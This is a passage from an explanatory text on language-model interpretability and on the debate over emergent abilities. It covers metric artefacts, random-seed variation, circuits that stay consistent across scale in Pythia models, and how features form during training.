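A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. If a single step adds a contribution from each number and compares the total to a threshold, it can't produce this feature. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs of totals have the same sum. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can instead compute features for particular combinations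 first and then merge them in a later layer.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active well outside arithmetic exercises, including in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts the minute at which a period ends, and in journal citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So this sub-feature has the same function in very different texts, even though each graph covers only one text.

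### Splitting the weights instead

Crosscoders and transcoders both learn from activations, and the transcoder's features come from a second network that may not work like the original. Another approach is to split the original weights into pieces that add up to them exactly, and to look for pieces such that only a few matter on any one input. Two ways of splitting a small matrix show why the inputs have to come into it:

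$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the layer only receives multiples of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. In the first split, one piece produces the whole output for each kind of input, and the other outputs zero. In the second split, both pieces are needed for every input. Both splits add up to the same weights, but the first is therefore the better guess at which separate computations the layer performs.

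Such pieces would belong to the original network and stay the same across prompts. The method could also apply to the matrices that determine where a head attends, which the transcoder leaves unchanged. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed parameter decomposition among several alternatives that had shown initial success in small-scale settings. Even when the pieces add up exactly, as in both splits above, someone still has to work out what each piece does and which pieces act together on a given prompt.

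## Sudden abilities from gradually improving sub-skills

Tracing shows how one model composes one answer, but most claims that large models are different in kind rest on much coarser evidence, the test scores of models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 137 abilities that only the larger models had, according to a survey titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

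Three-digit addition is the usual example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

The size at which this happens depends on the model as well as the task. In Wei and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They seem to have misread the lack of improvement, because PaLM, a Google model of a similar design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

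### Ten steps in a row

Composition alone can produce such a curve. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The model completes the task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

| Each step right | One step | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
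| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that improves from 70% to 80% on each step gains about 8 points on the ten-step task, but one that improves from 90% to 99% gains about 55. The slope of the curve is $np^{n-1}$, so with ten steps, an extra percentage point per step adds about 0.4 points to the total at $p = 0.7$ and about 9 points at $p = 0.99$. The total can therefore rise sharply without any special change inside the model at a particular value of $p$.

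The same arithmetic might explain why some techniques only help large models. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time when it answers directly, and writing out its reasoning takes ten steps that must all be correct. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, writing them out lowers its score to 3%, but at 90% per step the score rises to 35%. The technique starts to help at about 79% per step, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy can be enough to make it useful.

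Real steps are rarely independent. The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P = \Pr(\text{step 1}) \times \Pr(\text{step 2} \mid \text{step 1}) \times \dots \times \Pr(\text{step } n \mid \text{all earlier steps})$$

where each factor is the chance of getting a step right given that the earlier ones were right. Ten steps at 90% each can then give any result from 0% to 90%. The total is 90% if all the errors fall on the same tenth of the problems, and 0% if every problem contains exactly one error. Differences in difficulty usually push the total up. If half the problems are so easy that the model never errs, and it gets 80% of the steps right on the rest, its average is still 90% per step, but it solves 55% of the problems instead of 35%. Errors that cluster in this way make the curve less steep, and if they cluster perfectly the total just equals $p$.

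The formula also allows a jump that comes from a large change in a single step. Suppose nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds only 1% of the time, so the total success rate is below 1%. If the model then learns the tenth step as well as the others, the total rises to about 90%, even though the other nine steps haven't changed. Total scores alone can't show whether this happened or all ten steps improved together.

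### The argument that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps are of the gradual kind and come from the choice of metric. They started from the observation that prediction error usually falls smoothly as models grow. If a model with $N$ parameters has an average loss of $(N/c)^\alpha$ per token, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative, it picks the right token with probability $\exp(-(N/c)^\alpha)$. For an answer of $L$ tokens that must be entirely right,

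$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\big(-(N/c)^\alpha\big)^L$$

This is the same $p^n$ formula, with tokens as the steps. It assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't really true, according to a footnote. If the metric is instead the expected number of wrong tokens, it is about $L(1-p)$, which is proportional to the error per token and shows no jump.

The formula fits the three addition figures surprisingly well. It implies that $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ should shrink by a constant factor every time the model doubles in size. Between 6 and 13 billion parameters it falls from 4.61 to 2.53, which gives $\alpha \approx -0.78$. Continuing at that rate to 175 billion gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%, compared with the reported 80%. The formula therefore predicts most of the jump from two scores that look like a flat line. But this is a calculation after the fact from very few numbers, and rounding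 in the 1% figure alone could put the forecast anywhere from 63% to 81%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when scored on whether the whole answer was right, but the same outputs improved gradually when scored by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct. They also generated more test problems, because a hundred questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. On the larger test, all the models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

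Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes as a threshold on a hidden score. Suppose a question has two options, and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 45% to 55% as the model gets larger. If graders count only the option with the higher probability, the model's score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20.

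To see how common this was, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many researchers. More than 92% of the abilities marked as emergent on BIG-Bench were measured with one of two metrics, exact match or multiple choice. LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump on some tasks under the multiple choice metric, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. By picking a strict enough metric, they also made several kinds of image network seem to gain abilities suddenly, although nobody had reported such jumps in vision.

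Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022. They pointed out that exact-match scoring can hide small improvements that compound, and they found on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss improved while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps become good when they do.

### When only the right answer counts

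In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei replied that for something like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Berti and colleagues give an example of what partial credit can miss. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

The right metric depends on what someone wants to know. If a dangerous task takes ten steps, the risk to people depends on whether the model completes all ten, which all-or-nothing scoring measures. But a model that gets each step right 70% of the time rarely completes all ten, so its score gives little warning. Partial credit is a better guide to what is happening inside the model and when the next jump will come.

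Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the abilities remain unpredictable because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell which metrics will show a jump. The formula partly addresses this by predicting that scores will rise late and steeply when answers are long and get no partial credit, but a forecaster still has to know how many steps a task takes and how fast each one is improving. Digits are an obvious choice of steps for adding numbers, but the steps in answering a question about law are much less obvious.

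Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger arithmetic tests on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to almost 100% looks modest. They make a second objection about the BIG-Bench analysis, which divided the total range of results on a task by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models and counted a jump only if this score was above 100. A task on which four models got 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5. These objections weaken the claim that jumps are rare in BIG-Bench. They matter less for the arithmetic tests, where the question was whether a smooth formula fits the results, and it roughly does.

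Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. His experiments compared outputs, so they can show that the scores are explainable without such an effect, but not what a search inside the models would find.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain even under a continuous metric, so the choice of metric doesn't explain all of them. Wei and colleagues found sharp rises even with partial credit in a few tasks, including arithmetic with an altered rule and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

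*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared the test scores of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters with their loss on ordinary text at many points in training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, in the probability of the correct answer and in the Brier score, which suggests it is not an artefact of grading answers as right or wrong. But it does not show that ability jumps suddenly with scale, because loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows, so an improvement over a narrow range of loss can be spread over a wide range of compute.

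Berti and colleagues describe a cleaner case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text and varied the model's size and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but above that share it began to learn them. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an ideal learner that divides a limited capacity among its data. Such a learner would give the biographies no capacity until learning them reduced the overall loss more than learning extra web text did. The threshold is real, but its proposed cause is competition for capacity rather than the composition of skills.

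Several continuous measurements can also change together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in word length, vocabulary and the statistical distribution of the model's text. The choice of a single metric is unlikely to explain all three. But these measurements all describe the model's output, so they suggest when something inside the model may have changed but don't identify the change.

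### The same model, trained two hundred times

Most graphs of ability against size show only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. For one task, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

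At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models got wider or deeper, the share that succeeded rose gradually. The most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where the successful group became the larger one.

An invented example shows how this can look like emergence. Suppose the probability that a training run succeeds rises steadily across four model sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump, where every model below some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The researcher also has a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

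To check whether the two groups were an artefact of exact match, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. The two groups remained. So each run either learns the general method or fails to, and its chance of learning it changes gradually with size. This contradicts both the view that smooth metrics turn everything into smooth curves and the view that an ability becomes available at the size where the jump appears.

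Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change with size. No run succeeded in the smallest models, but a group of highly successful runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Models with one layer added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never generalised to longer numbers at any width the researchers tried. They take the size at which successful runs first appeared as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in much larger models, so a researcher with one run per size would have put the threshold too high. Zhao and colleagues didn't identify what the successful models compute.

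Training a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then continued training them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. When questions made up 10%, the smaller models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With over 20% questions, all of the smaller models scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level consistently with 10% questions.

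These scores depend on both a model's ability to reply in the right format and its knowledge of the subject. Models that scored near zero had failed at the format, so they got no credit for any knowledge of the subject. This is the missing-step case, in which one factor of the product is near zero. The evidence is less direct than for the small transformers, because all 80 models kept most of the same pretrained weights.

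Larger models didn't always do better. In another experiment, models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order, and a test with more complicated sentences showed which rule a model had learned. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, following neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models followed a rule more consistently, but some of them followed the wrong one.

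Very small differences can decide between such outcomes. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ can alter the outcome of training as much as redrawing all the weights. Havlík takes this sensitivity as a sign that networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that their abilities are genuinely emergent, and thinks the argument about metrics misses the point. But sensitivity alone doesn't show emergence, since a coin toss is also extremely sensitive to how it starts and produces no new organisation. To support Havlík's conclusion, researchers would have to find what the successful runs have in common inside the network.

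Averaging across models can hide sudden jumps in ability. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that tested several thousand publicly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. A curve that pools models in this way would be smooth even if every family of models jumped, as long as they jumped at different sizes.

### One missing piece

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment an ability appeared. They studied Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model reads the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9.

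All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this. Some of the smaller models never did, and the rest learned it at very different times, later on average than the large ones. In individual models, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for most of the early training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies, which at that stage were 1,000 training steps apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so the grading method doesn't explain the jump.

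The researchers then compared the copies from just before and just after. They ran the later copy on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns, and forced heads in the earlier copy to use the same patterns, leaving the rest of that copy unchanged. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest effect recovered most of the gain. Two of the heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token and to the token to be copied, the two parts of an induction circuit. The experiment gave similar results on three other tasks, including identifying which person in a sentence receives something.

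In a copying task, directing a head's attention to the right token supplies much of the answer. But the earlier copy still had to read that token and turn it into a prediction. It could do both, so it already had most of the necessary parts but could not yet find the right token. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final measurement, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

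They built an artificial task to find out why such patterns appear suddenly. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. The model has to learn which three without being given them. Attending to only one or two of the right bits doesn't help, because the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even, so training has no partly correct pattern to improve on. The loss stayed level for long periods and fell in steps, one for each newly learned output bit. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

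Longer inputs made the search harder. In a different task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when its attention was biased towards the right cells, it started to improve after about 100. Adding attention heads also helped, presumably because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often, even though there is no threshold in size. Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that they tested only simple abilities, so it is unclear whether reasoning or coding skills emerge in the same way.

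### Abrupt parts and a smooth whole

The quantization model of Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark offers an explanation for why a model's total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns individual skills suddenly. As Baherwani and colleagues summarise it, a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and these small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

A toy calculation shows how this can work. Let the most common skill be needed for some share of predictions, the next for a quarter of that share, the next for a ninth, and in general the $k$-th for $1/k^2$ of it. If a model learns skills in that order and has learned $n$ of them, the share of predictions that it still gets wrong is proportional to

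$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

Doubling the number of skills halves the remaining errors. For large $n$ this looks like a smooth power law, even though each skill appeared suddenly.

The quantization model and the $p^n$ account make nearly opposite predictions. The $p^n$ account predicts gradual improvement on each step, with steep curves on tasks that need many steps. The quantization model predicts that narrow skills improve in jumps, even under continuous scores, and that averages over many skills are smooth. GPT-3's per-digit accuracy in arithmetic fits the $p^n$ account, while Pythia's copying fits the quantization model. Both accounts could be true. Getting a single digit right may depend on many small skills that the model learns at different times, so accuracy per digit rises smoothly, and getting a whole sum right depends on several digits.

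Gradual additions can also produce a real threshold, as they do in percolation, the study of when separate connections join up into one large network. Krakauer and colleagues give adding edges to a graph as a typical setting for emergence. Imagine a model that knows a large number of concepts and learns links between random pairs of them, one at a time. It can relate two concepts if some chain of links joins them. Let $c$ be the average number of links per concept and $S$ the share of concepts in the largest connected group. A concept is outside that group only if none of its links lead into it, which has probability $e^{-cS}$, so

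$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

If $c$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $S = 0$, and the connected groups are all tiny compared with the whole. At $c = 1.1$, the largest group contains 18% of all concepts, and at $c = 1.5$ it contains 58%. The share of pairs that the model can relate is roughly $S^2$, which is 0 when $c$ is 1 or less, 3% at $c = 1.1$, and 34% at $c = 1.5$.

The change is in how the links are arranged as a whole. No link is more important than the others, and $S$ is continuous, so no strict metric is involved. As with Anderson's phase transitions, the threshold is perfectly sharp only for an infinite number of concepts. We need evidence from language models themselves, not just the mathematics of random graphs, to tell whether their knowledge joins up in this way. A real model would also have to follow the chains, which are long near the threshold, with a limited number of layers and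 some chance of error at each link.

### Telling a steep curve from a new mechanism

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone claiming an ability is emergent use a continuous score, separate easy problems from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples from the prompt, and look for something inside the model that changes before the visible jump. Berti and colleagues cite tests by Lu and colleagues of four model families on 22 tasks, in which almost every apparently emergent ability disappeared without the worked examples. Many of the separate jumps may therefore have been a single jump in the ability to learn from a prompt.

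GPT-3's addition doesn't pass the first of these checks. Steady improvement on individual digits is enough to explain the scores, although they are also compatible with the larger model adding in a new way. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the successful and unsuccessful models remain distinct even under a continuous score, but the mechanism that separates them is unknown.

The best evidence of a new mechanism comes from the Pythia models, where researchers found the change inside the model and could make the ability appear earlier by supplying that change. But the mechanism was new relative to earlier in a model's training, and some of the smaller models developed it too. Model size affected how soon and how often it appeared.

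Berti and colleagues propose three tests for emergence in the stricter sense that Krakauer and colleagues defend. A simple internal mechanism should track the ability, intervening on that mechanism should change the model's behaviour, and knowing the mechanism should be enough to predict that behaviour without the individual weights. Pythia's attention patterns do well on the first two tests. The third would require predicting a model's answers to new prompts from those patterns alone, which Baherwani and colleagues didn't attempt. No one has run even the first test on most of the 137 abilities in the original catalogue.

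## What changes inside models as they grow

Researchers need models that differ in little besides size to compare the insides of large and small models fairly. Larger models have often read more text as well, so any difference could come from their size or the extra text. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they all trained on the same dataset, for 300 billion tokens, in batches of 2.1 million tokens. Their developers also saved 154 copies of each model during training, so researchers can compare different sizes at the same point or follow a single model as it trains.

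### The same algorithm at several sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did both. They looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the best understood task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". The other tasks were choosing between "he" and "she", making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that a war ends after it starts.

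These circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers, not features. To find a circuit, the researchers prepared a corrupted version of each prompt, for instance one in which Mary gives the drink. They estimated how much the answer would change if a given connection carried activations from the corrupted prompt, and ranked the connections by this estimate. Then they searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance while every other connection carried corrupted activations.

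The circuit for "Mary" works in three steps:

1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit's steps in the 160-million-parameter model at the end of its training, then measured how far the other models relied on the same steps. For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the relevant heads with the effect of disabling everything that could have supplied the same information. If disabling everything lowers the score by 4 and disabling those heads alone lowers it by 3, the result for that step is 75%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the results were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last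 step. They stayed fairly steady through training once the circuit had formed.

The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head mainly continued sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday". It lost this function late in training, just as a head six layers further up took it over. The three-step rule therefore stays accurate for longer than any list of the model's heads, which makes it a useful coarse-graining. But the small model already follows the rule, so this organisation doesn't first appear in larger models.

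Larger models tended to have more components in their circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models also tended to keep the same components for longer. There were a few differences in kind. For example, the larger models' circuits used heads that detect duplicate tokens, but the 160-million-parameter model's did not.

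This is fairly good evidence of more of the same, for tasks of this kind. However, Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and every model except the smallest performed about equally well, so the experiment couldn't have found an organisation that only comes with abilities small models lack. If a score is just above 50%, another mechanism could also be responsible for much of the result. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show different trends.

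The timing was similar across sizes too. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn sooner. On the "Mary" task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like the 160-million-parameter model's.

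This seems to conflict with the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that larger Pythia models learned to copy sooner. But their largest model had 410 million parameters, which may be below the size at which larger models stop learning to copy sooner. Tigges and colleagues connect the shared timing to the quantization model, in which a network learns the most frequently useful skills first. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so they had the same skills to learn, in the same order of usefulness.

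### What a deeper model does with its extra layers

A larger circuit could contain longer chains of computation or just divide the same chain among more parts. A transformer's depth, or number of layers, limits how many steps it can take in a row. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models use their extra layers to compose further. Among 132 open models, the deeper ones generally scored better, even after controlling for other aspects of scale, but the scores alone are not enough to determine what the extra layers do.

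They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, on ten grade-school maths problems. If $h_l$ is the residual stream before layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the layer's attention and MLP parts add, the layer's relative contribution is

$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

This stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream gets longer with depth while training discourages the large weights that would compensate. That alone wouldn't explain such a sharp drop.

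The direction of each addition changed at the same point. Suppose the stream is $(4, 0)$, where the first number is the strength of a "Texas" feature. A layer that adds $(0, 1)$ writes something new, at right angles to the existing stream. A layer that adds $(-1, 0)$ partly erases "Texas", and one that adds $(1, 0)$ strengthens it. Layers in much of the first half of Llama tended to erase existing features, whereas layers after the middle tended to strengthen them. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition complicates this reading, and that a layer can write new features while erasing or strengthening old ones.

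To test causes, they skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the later layers' contributions changed. If $\bar h$ is the stream in the run with the skipped layer, the change at a later layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

A layer that normally adds $(2, 0)$ but adds $(2, 1)$ after an earlier layer is skipped has changed by a half. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it altered the prediction of the current token about as much. The late layers are evidently important, but they work mostly independently of each other. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the late layers don't seem to prepare intermediate results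 for later use.

A model that composes further when a problem needs it should use later layers for harder problems. But when Csordás and colleagues compared questions that required different numbers of facts, and maths problems of different difficulty, the layers that mattered were no deeper for the harder ones. They also replaced individual tokens' vectors with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. Numbers for later steps of the calculation didn't stay important for longer, as they should if the model needed an earlier result before it could use them.

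This is compatible with the two-step circuit that turns "Dallas" into "Austin". When Biran and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 13B on two-step queries, it typically reached both the intermediate fact and the answer in the first half of its layers. A network can combine two facts in those layers without using the rest to add a third or fourth. But Csordás and colleagues ran a limited set of tests and found no evidence that models use later layers this way, which doesn't show that they never do. Their layer-skipping measurements also used few prompts, though they did try to catch rare deep computations by recording the largest effect over all tokens and prompts rather than the average.

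Their most direct comparison of sizes used two independently trained Qwen models, one shallow and one deep. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a single matrix to predict the deep model's stream from the shallow model's. Suppose the models have 20 and 40 layers. If the deep model does everything the shallow one does and then continues, the shallow model's last layer should match the deep model's twentieth, and the deep model's later layers should have no good match. If the deep model spreads the same work over more layers, layer 5 of the shallow model should match layer 10 of the deep one, and layer 10 should match layer 20. They found the second pattern, in which layers at the same relative depth matched best.

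So the deeper model appears to go through much the same sequence of representations, with smaller changes at each layer. However, even the best match between layers may not be complete. The deeper model could have features that the shallower one lacks, and if they make up a small share of its activations, they wouldn't change which layers match best.

Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on maths. The extra layers may therefore matter for some abilities even if removing them barely changes a broad test score.

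### When features form during training

Following one model through training shows a clearer change of organisation. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using crosscoders that read the same middle layer in 32 training snapshots. Training the crosscoder shrinks a feature's output vector to almost nothing in any snapshot where the feature is absent, so the vector's length indicates when the feature exists.

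Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random network before training. Their strength dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. The others started to form around step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) and reached full strength at different times, some abruptly and some gradually. Most of these new features then persisted for over 60% of the snapshots. Features present both before and after step 1,000 generally turned nearly perpendicular to their old directions, then rotated slowly.

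The model's loss had already fallen a long way before it started building features, so it must have been learning something else first. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with tables of how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value that such tables allow. The researchers propose that a model first learns these coarse statistics and starts building features once learning more of them would barely reduce the loss.

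They also measured how crowded the features were. If $W_i$ is a feature's output direction at one snapshot and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length one, the feature's share of the space is

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others gets a share of 1. When five arrows are spaced evenly around a circle, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each gets $1/2.5 = 0.4$, and the five shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions. If all five arrows pointed the same way, each would get 0.2 and the total would be 1. In both Pythia models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues think the original features are first compressed to make room for the new ones.

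Simple features tend to form before complicated ones, but the trend is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5 based on the text that activated them most. The correlation between this rating and when a feature peaked was 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The order is clearer for particular types of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue repeated text, and features that depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction uses information about the previous token, so it makes sense that induction features appeared later. But induction *heads* form much earlier than these features, and the timing Olsson and colleagues found corresponds to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. The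 model may learn the general copying mechanism first and keep adding features that use it long afterwards.

Features for one grammatical task also formed in stages. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. The features that contributed most to the correct verb changed during training. Across this and two other tasks, keeping a few dozen features was enough to restore the performance of the 160-million-parameter model, and removing a few dozen was enough to destroy it.

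A model can learn the later parts of a computation before the earlier ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises research on how models learn new facts when training continues on new text. A rough circuit forms quickly, then its layout settles and further training improves the calculations within it. The middle and later layers first learn to retrieve a fact, and the early layers develop a richer representation of its subject afterwards.

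Ge and colleagues found the same two phases in models whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 40. Their work therefore shows that the organisation of these models changes with training but is continuous across sizes. They studied only one family of models and used simple tasks.

### Double descent and the shape of the weights

The most specific claim that larger networks develop a new internal organisation concerns double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data usually falls, then rises as the network starts to overfit (match accidental details of its training data), then falls again. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit its training data exactly.

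Ordinary linear regression shows why the second fall happens. Take $n$ training examples with independent random inputs and noisy labels, and a model with $p$ weights. If several settings of the weights fit equally well, choose the one with the smallest weights. When the noise has variance 1, it adds the following amount to the expected squared error on new data:

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\; \text{for } p < n-1, \qquad\quad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\; \text{for } p > n+1$$

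| Weights, with 100 examples | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, only one setting of the weights fits all the labels, noise included, and it usually needs some very large weights. With 1,000 weights, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise so thinly that it hardly affects new predictions. The table leaves out the first fall in error, which happens as a very small model gains the weights it needs to capture the real pattern.

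Double descent also occurs in linear regression, which has no hidden layers that could reorganise, so Krakauer and colleagues conclude that double descent alone is not evidence of emergence. They are more persuaded by a result from Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, who looked at what happens to a network's weights at the peak in test error.

Each neuron in a layer has a list of incoming weights, and these lists vary more in some directions than in others. The weight spectrum gives the amount of variation in each direction, from largest to smallest. An earlier paper, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024), studies convolutional neural networks, the type of image network to which InceptionV1 belongs. It treats the spectrum of a trained network as a mixture of a learned part and a random part mostly left over from the initial weights. The learned part occupies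 relatively few directions.

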